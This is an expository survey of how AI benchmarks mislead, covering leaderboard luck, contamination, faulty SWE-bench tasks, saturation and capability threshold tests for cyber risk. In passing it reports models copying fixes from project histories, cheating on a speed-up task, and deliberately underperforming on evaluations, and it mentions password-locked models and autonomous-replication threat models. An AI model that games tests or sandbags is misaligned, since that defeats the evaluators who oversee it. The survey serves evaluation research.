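More recent work from Hardt's group treats comparing models as the main purpose of a benchmark. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, collecting just one label per item is best. This makes sense if the money saved pays for more items, because a larger test set can still rank models more reliably even though the wrong labels distort every model's score. The group also proved that progress can stall after a few rounds on benchmarks that keep adding items chosen to make current models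 fail, so adding such items may not fix an overused test set.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to a head-to-head leaderboard keep writing new prompts, so models aren't tested repeatedly on a fixed set. Ratings still depend partly on luck, so a developer that can test many models and publish only the best rating can end up publishing one inflated by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena (now Arena) had let some developers publish results this way without telling the public.

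"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined records of 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. In a sample of votes collected early in 2025, the researchers identified 27 private models that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard. The developers didn't have to publish the results for all these models. The researchers found no academic laboratory that had tested a model privately.

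Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs. The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only have been luck, though some of the gap between the different versions may have been a real difference in quality.

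The same ambiguity affects their simulations. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the benefit of private testing, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. In both cases the simulated variants differ in quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, and luck alone would probably give less. If the margins for the identical copies are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would be overrated by roughly 20 points on average. Fresh votes after release could remove that excess if the leaderboard discarded the votes used to choose the winner.

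Private testing also gives developers more data, because each model they enter collects prompts from visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while a model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in at most 3.3%. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 models, 64% of them open, without announcing it.

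This data is valuable because it shows what Arena visitors ask and prefer. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised the Arena's share of that data from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. This is stronger evidence of a distorted ranking than the simulations are. It shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not what any particular company did with it. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals.

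In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements as a result of the discussions, but it disputed parts of the criticism. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. This could explain much of the unequal sampling without favouritism, but the leading developers would still receive more data to help them stay ahead.

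Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. They also wanted the same removal rules for open and closed models. By September 2025, LMArena had begun publicly logging all changes to its methodology, and its policy restricted the leaderboard to generally available models. That restriction addresses one of the paper's complaints, that the version on the leaderboard might not be the one customers could use. It doesn't by itself prevent a developer from testing many versions privately and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

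## Training for the test, faulty tasks and saturation

A benchmark score can rise without a matching gain in ability for several reasons besides luck. The model may have been trained on the test answers (contamination) or on very similar tasks. It may have exploited a weakness in the test's scoring. The testers may also have improved the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, without changing the model. Testers need a different method to detect each of these.

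### Contamination

Language models train on text that includes many published test questions and some of their answers, so a developer can contaminate a model without meaning to. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, reviews earlier research on how this happens. Test items can enter the training data word for word, as paraphrases, or inside another data set derived from the benchmark. A simple search for matching text reliably finds only the word-for-word copies.

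Developers can check their own training data more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked first for identical stretches of text, then near-duplicates, and finally reworded versions of the same task. They checked only those training tasks, so they couldn't rule out contamination from a model's earlier training.

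Outsiders usually can't compare a model's training data with a test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap and don't let other people see the training data. Outsiders can still ask a model to recite a test item or its solution. A model that can do this has almost certainly seen the item, but one that can't may still have seen it and benefited from it.

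### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of the test's items, much as a student works through practice papers before an exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, but they don't regard it as malpractice.

Training for the test can begin with the choice of general training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too much computing power, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top 10%, then kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text. A search for leaked test items might find nothing in such data, even though the developer chose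 it to resemble the benchmark.

Training a model on legal multiple-choice questions may teach it some law, or only how to answer multiple-choice questions. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, but they can learn more by giving other models the same training and checking whether the first model still scores higher.

### Exploiting the scoring

Some models find ways to score well without doing the task. Coding benchmarks often use old bugs from public software projects, and a project's later history contains the human programmer's fix. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that Epoch deletes that history and blocks internet access when it runs one such benchmark, so that models can't look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models,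 dropped a related benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories.

Testers usually have to examine what a model did, because cheating and honest success can receive the same score. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gives AI agents two hours to make a language model run faster. An agent could cheat by substituting a smaller model or returning text prepared in advance, so a second AI agent inspects each run for cheating. It flagged 11 of 180 runs. People checked 50 of the runs by hand and found no wrongly flagged runs and one violation that the inspector had missed. The benchmark also scores agents on different requests from the ones they practised on, which makes it harder to tune a system to the practice script.

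### Tuning the harness

A better harness can greatly raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and usage limits, and the key models it reran scored significantly higher.

Testers can measure this effect by running the same model in several harnesses. A model that scores higher in a better harness really can solve more tasks with those tools. But the higher score is misleading when a developer compares a new model in a good harness with an old model in a poor one and attributes the whole difference to the new model.

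### Train before test

Train-before-test corrects for unequal practice by giving every model the same preparation, as in the tune-before-test experiment on Winogrande. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Newer models had seemed to get more accuracy than older ones from the same computing power. After the shared training, accuracy depended on computing power in the same way for both generations. The training also largely removed the sudden jumps in accuracy that other researchers had described as "emergent" abilities of large models. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU may therefore have been better preparation for this kind of exam.

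Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, then asked whether the same preparation would make different benchmarks agree about which models are best. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's τ, a measure of how similar two rankings are:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

Without shared training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, as Zhang (2026) reports in a post about the paper, so they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With shared training, τ rose to 0.76, according to a summary on the Paper Notes website, which raises the agreement to about 88% of pairs. Within a single family of models, the agreement became almost perfect. Nearly the whole table of scores could then be reconstructed from one number for each model and one for each benchmark.

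Dehghani and colleagues had found that the choice of tasks can change which model wins. The new result suggests that some of those reversals happen because models were trained differently for the tasks, not because they have different strengths. But rankings that agree can still be wrong for a particular purpose. Giving models the same training before a test shows how well they can do after that training, but a customer who wants to use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs without it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend testing models directly to find out whether they are ready to use.

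### A version without training data

Many benchmarks have no suitable practice set. MMLU tests knowledge, but its practice questions mostly test reading comprehension, and AIME, a mathematics competition, has no official practice set. The choice of practice data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

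Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two steps:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format of the task.
2. The model answers each test question several times. The procedure treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it.

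The second step never uses the real answers. Accuracy on MATH500 changed by less than one point when Wang and Heckel chose a different problem for the first step.

They applied this preparation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points in the published results, but the gap almost disappeared once all the models had the same preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, was an exception. It kept its lead, so that kind of training probably did add some ability.

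Wang and Heckel checked whether models trained on the test questions, without their answers, were memorising them. They trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models hadn't simply memorised particular questions. The check doesn't show whether the training brought out reasoning ability the original model already had or taught it something new, so the conclusion that most of the published gains came only from familiarity is a little too strong. The result still shows that the original model could easily be trained to reach similar performance.

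Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Wang and Heckel found that, after preparation for a medical diagnosis test, models that had scored poorly on it did about as well as human doctors.

### How many data sets it takes to reach first place

Many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks, and a developer can train on just some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) asks how many tasks a developer would need to train on to rig the ranking. It uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Each task is like a voter who ranks the models, and training on a task is like bribing that voter to rank the developer's model first.

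If the leaderboard uses a plain average over m tasks, the developer should choose the tasks where its model has the most room to improve. It needs the smallest number k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × (leader's average − own average)

where G₁ is the largest possible gain on any task, G₂ the next largest, and so on. On a ten-task benchmark, a model that averages 70% is 100 points in total behind a leader that averages 80%. If the model scores only 40% on two of the tasks, perfect scores on those two would add 120 points and put it in first place.

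Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for every model on two real leaderboards, using four ways of combining the scores. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks.

| Way of combining scores | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority: beat or tie with each rival on at least half the tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
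| Mean win rate: average share of models beaten or tied on each task | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The figures are for the median model, which usually starts well behind the leader, so a strong contender needs fewer. On MMLU, two models besides the leader could have reached first place under a plain average by training on five subjects or fewer, but none could have done so under mean win rate.

Mean win rate is harder to manipulate because a huge gain on one task earns a model credit only for the rivals it passes on that task. But adding or removing other models can change a model's position. Partly for this reason, HELM, the suite that supplied the MMLU scores, switched from mean win rate to average scores in its 2025 version.

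These numbers assume that training on a task brings a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere. Real training may bring smaller gains or make the model worse at other tasks, so a developer would probably need more tasks than the table shows. The comparison between the four methods is more informative than any single number. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This offers little practical protection, because ordinary software solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards.

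### SWE-bench Verified, from adoption to withdrawal

Faulty tasks make these problems worse, because a model that has seen the expected answer can pass a test that rejects other correct answers. This happened on SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the human fix. The model writes a change, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on it. Some tests check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

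OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a warning with exact wording that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, assigning three to each task. It discarded a task if even one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks, because the tasks came from public websites.

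Developers soon began to report SWE-bench Verified scores whenever they released a leading model. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports that at least 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

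- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't requested. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

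OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to this subset. About 82 of the tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 and still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated and considered relatively low. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If about 16% of the tasks are nearly impossible to solve fairly, a model that solves tasks fairly can't score much above 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that limit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a parameter around that time.

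To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had the solutions and could vary its questions over 15 turns, while another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only the task's identification number.

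This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI didn't report how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same, saying that improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

A benchmark that fails good solutions can also pass poor ones. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review changes written by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks, but their maintainers are well placed to judge what the projects would accept.

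### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks in four programming languages, and OpenAI's questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, which its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately.

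| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Tasks found faulty | About 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Share of all tasks | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |
| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| OpenAI's withdrawal | February 2026 | July 2026 |

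The best-scoring model on SWE-bench Pro passed about 587 tasks, or 80.3%. By the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may also have guessed unstated requirements or remembered the original code. The total score doesn't show which explanation applies to which task.

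The exact number of faulty tasks is uncertain. The human reviewers and the AI agents disagreed about some of them, and OpenAI closely reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two may not conflict, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmark tasks from scratch, because programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

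### Saturation

A sound benchmark can still stop being useful when the best systems all receive nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021 that saturated quickly.

Saturation can also be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task the benchmark was built to measure. It becomes a problem when models still differ in ways the test can no longer detect.

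Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each. They compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and divided the gap by an estimate of its uncertainty:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks at 0.7 or above, which they count as high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. When they considered all the properties together, age and the number of test items were most consistently associated with saturation.

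The result for test size is partly built into the formula. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the square root of the number of items rather than the number itself. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.86, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With 10,000 items, the index is 0.47. An ordinary standard error would give only 0.05 for the smaller test. When the researchers tried the ordinary calculation, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends a good deal on how they chose to measure saturation.

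The index also doesn't require high scores. A benchmark would look saturated if five models all scored about 20% on it, although the task would be far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation when the models are below the benchmark's ceiling, and they acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart.

### What private test sets protect

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation. This seems to contradict the SWE-bench audits, which found that public tasks and solutions had clearly leaked into training.

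Hiding a benchmark's tasks prevents models from learning the answers in advance, which keeps scores meaningful. It doesn't stop developers from training models on similar tasks or stop models from genuinely improving, so scores can still bunch together at the top even when no model has seen the answers. Experts can delay this by writing harder tasks with fewer faults, but Akhtar and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of expertise from that of the benchmarks' age.

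The evidence against private test sets is also weak. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its results are a good reason for designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but they don't justify publishing the answers. OpenAI still recommends privately written tasks, password protection and "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that help developers find test material and remove it from their training data.

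Keeping a benchmark's tasks private makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Anyone could inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and at least two groups did. When the tasks are private, users have to trust the owner to look for errors and report them.

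## How a capability threshold test is built and read

People who build capability threshold tests describe a harmful outcome they fear, list the activities it requires, turn those activities into repeatable tasks and choose the score that will trigger action. They then try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, and someone decides what to do about the result.

Each step loses some information about the real danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, covers every step for a threshold called High, one of the cybersecurity ability levels in the company's Preparedness Framework.

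| Step | What OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harmful outcome | Severe harm from cyber operations that a model makes easier to scale up | Harms that nobody thought to describe |
| List the activities | Three skills that past attacks had required | Routes that human attackers never used |
| Write repeatable tasks | Security puzzles, faulty web applications and 15 scenarios on simulated networks | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |
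| Fix the score | A pass mark on each of three tests | How much a given score changes the chance of harm |
| Elicit the best performance | Security tools and up to 16 attempts per task | Abilities that a better prompt or a larger budget would bring out |
| Decide | Treat the model as High | The difference between showing an ability and failing to rule it out |

### From a feared outcome to a set of tasks

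Beth Barnes of METR told Filan that her group tries to connect real-world events to measurements that testers can repeat. One of METR's threat models was autonomous replication, in which a model finds computers to run on without human help. METR first asked what this would involve, such as paying for servers while a government tried to prevent it. The testers then had to turn each activity into a task they could code and run many times.

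The task is always less realistic than the activity, partly because testers can't let a model commit crimes. The most realistic version might also take weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Testers therefore write shorter tasks, which are cheaper and produce more results to average. Barnes would ideally go further and reduce the hard parts to a set of questions, such as whether the model can recognise that its plan is failing. That test would be quick to run, but someone would have to show that the answers still predict the original danger.

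Tests designed for people can mislead at this stage. Barnes thinks a medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but is much less reliable for a model, because models have different strengths from people. Test writers also tend to choose material that is easy to label or collect from the internet, and models often master it before they can do the real work.

OpenAI chose which activities to test by studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each had required the attackers to find advanced security flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. This gives the tests a firm basis in history, but a model might cause harm in a way no human attacker has tried.

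*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this a bottleneck assessment because the test looks for abilities whose absence currently prevents severe harm. The report warns that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. Testing models one at a time can also miss what an attacker could do with two models that have complementary strengths.

The Forum describes two methods, one that takes less work and one that is more realistic. The first compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. Anthropic reasoned this way about the risk of misaligned behaviour from Claude Opus 5. It considered the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk of that kind. This reasoning depends on the earlier judgement being correct.

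The more realistic method simulates a large part of the threat. Novices might attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without, so that researchers can measure how much the model helps. These studies are expensive and remove some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory. They can also miss a real effect if they have too few participants.

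### Choosing the score that triggers action

According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of the hardest parts of the process is deciding what score means that a model has lowered a barrier to harm. Developers often use human experts' performance as a guide. If a novice with a model still does much worse than an expert on a necessary technical task, the developer may conclude that the barrier remains. That conclusion assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when performance approaches expert level.

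What counts as expert level depends on the test and on which percentile of experts the developer chooses. OpenAI asked 19 scientists with doctorates to find errors in published laboratory procedures. Their median score was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. On a set of 350 virology questions, the median expert scored 22.1%, and every model scored higher. For another troubleshooting test, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. A developer that used the median would set a lower threshold and probably act sooner.

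Human results can also be too low for accidental reasons. METR gave a research engineer from Anthropic one of the tasks it intended as a red line. The engineer spent all the available time on an ambitious approach that failed, and scored nothing. Trying the simple improvements first would have earned some credit. Testers who relied on this one attempt would have badly underestimated what experts can do.

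Some tests have no threshold for action. Owain Evans, who helped create a data set for testing situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances), has said that the data set has no clear danger threshold. Researchers can still use it to track whether this knowledge grows from one model to the next. But a developer that sees the score rise from 50% to 60% has no rule for how to respond, whereas OpenAI had promised particular safeguards for any model that reached High.

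### Tests that give early warning

Developers need time to prepare safeguards, so they may want a test to trigger before a model reaches the real threshold. OpenAI calls the pass marks on its three cyber tests "canary thresholds", after the canaries that warned miners of gas.

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. It can rule High out for a model that does poorly on any of them, because the model lacks an ability that High requires, but a model that passes all three might still be unable to attack well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

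People can lose this distinction when they report the result. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex in a post as the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's safeguards were the same either way, but a reader of the post would think the company had shown that the model had this level of capability, when it had only failed to rule it out.

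Early-warning tests produce false alarms by design, and the extra safeguards that follow can slow down or block legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum considers it reasonable to err towards false alarms, because missing a harmful ability is worse than testing a harmless model further. The tests can still miss a dangerous model if a skill they treat as necessary for causing harm isn't. For example, a model that can't find advanced flaws itself might fail OpenAI's first test but still be able to cause severe harm by using flaws that other people had found.

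### Bringing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance. It matters because users may later find a better prompt, and a thief could retrain a stolen model. Outside testers may also suspect a developer of tuning its model to fail their tasks, and elicitation makes that harder.

The elicitation guidelines that METR wrote for testers treat three kinds of failure differently:

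- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that would work on nearly any task. The model may refuse to answer, for instance, or a bug may cut off its instructions. Testers should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons badly about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome them on practice tasks, but if they appear in the final test, the failures stand.
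- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix that might cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but one that checks less may make mistakes. Testers can either correct these failures by hand or look for a general fix on the practice tasks and accept whatever failures are left.

OpenAI applies a version of the rule on refusals when it checks a model against a threshold. On one of its biology tests, GPT-5.2-thinking declined to give a full answer 30% of the time, which made it look weaker than similar models. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, restarted the model when it gave up or asked for hints.

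METR called its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It recommends trying the procedure on a model whose abilities testers already know. Testers could also try it on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether the procedure uncovers the ability.

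METR couldn't fine-tune the early version of GPT-4 it tested, so the testers made up for weaknesses they expected developers to fix soon. The model had trouble using websites, for example, so a person operated the browser on its instructions. The model still failed at later stages, which suggested that better browsing alone wouldn't make it dangerous. Barnes told Filan that the public later discovered fewer hidden abilities in GPT-4 than METR had expected. But she knew of no systematic way to be confident that nobody would find a trick that made a model much more capable. She would be more reassured if a model couldn't learn a clearly necessary skill even after training on examples of it. In most cases, she said, models learned such skills about as well as people.

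The amount of computing a model may use also affects the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) on each of its shorter cyber tasks. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that old and new models can be compared. On a longer simulated attack, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached the limit. A failure therefore shows only that the model couldn't complete the task within the token limit.

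Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming, perhaps because it recognises the test. In 2024, Barnes thought this was implausible for the models of the time but likely to become a concern. By February 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology.

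### How many failures it takes to rule something out

Suppose a model fails a task in all 10 of its runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 10 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. Testers can reject any value of p that would make this less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

If a model fails all n runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time.

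| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

How low the bound needs to be depends on how many times an attacker could try. An attacker with a 5% success rate who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real target, though, an early failure might alert the defenders and end the attack.

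A single genuine success shows that the model can do the task, however many other runs fail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. Even with three successes in 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the probability of three or more successes would be about 2.5%, and if it were 65%, the probability of three or fewer would be about the same.

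These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the success rate stays the same. If a bug blocks the model every time, testers learn no more from 59 failures than from one. Even many runs on one simulated network reveal little about other networks.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI counts a network scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time. This rule makes sense for finding out whether an attack is possible. To test consistency, OpenAI instead uses the average success rate of single attempts, since an unreliable attacker would find it harder to scale up or go unnoticed.

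### AISI's simulated corporate network

AISI's test The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed all 32 steps in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

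In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of 10 attempts. The increase from three in 10 could be due to chance. The 95% interval for six in 10 is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for three in 10, and if the two versions were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. It completed that network in three of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

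One extra success also means little in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model completed AISI's attack in two of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gave three. The intervals are about 3% to 56% for two completions and 7% to 65% for three. Either result shows that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack, but not whether it is less reliable than the first version of Mythos Preview.

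AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the successes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI was also cautious about the earlier failure on Cooling Tower, a test focused on industrial control systems. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

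AISI is now developing networks with active defences. It expects tests without such defences to become so easy that they can't distinguish between the strongest models, let alone show whether a model could get past a competent security team.

### OpenAI's High and Critical designations

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes an existing bottleneck to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon.

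Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex had uneven results on OpenAI's three tests. It matched the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on security puzzles and scored 90% on web applications, up from 87%. It improved most clearly on the simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor had passed eight. Under the 16-trial rule, the upper bound on its success rate in each of the three scenarios it failed is still 17%. Irregular also gave the model a separate set of realistic multi-stage scenarios, and it solved none of them. That result made it less likely that the model had reached High, but OpenAI kept the precaution.

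A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out this level for an upcoming model called Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

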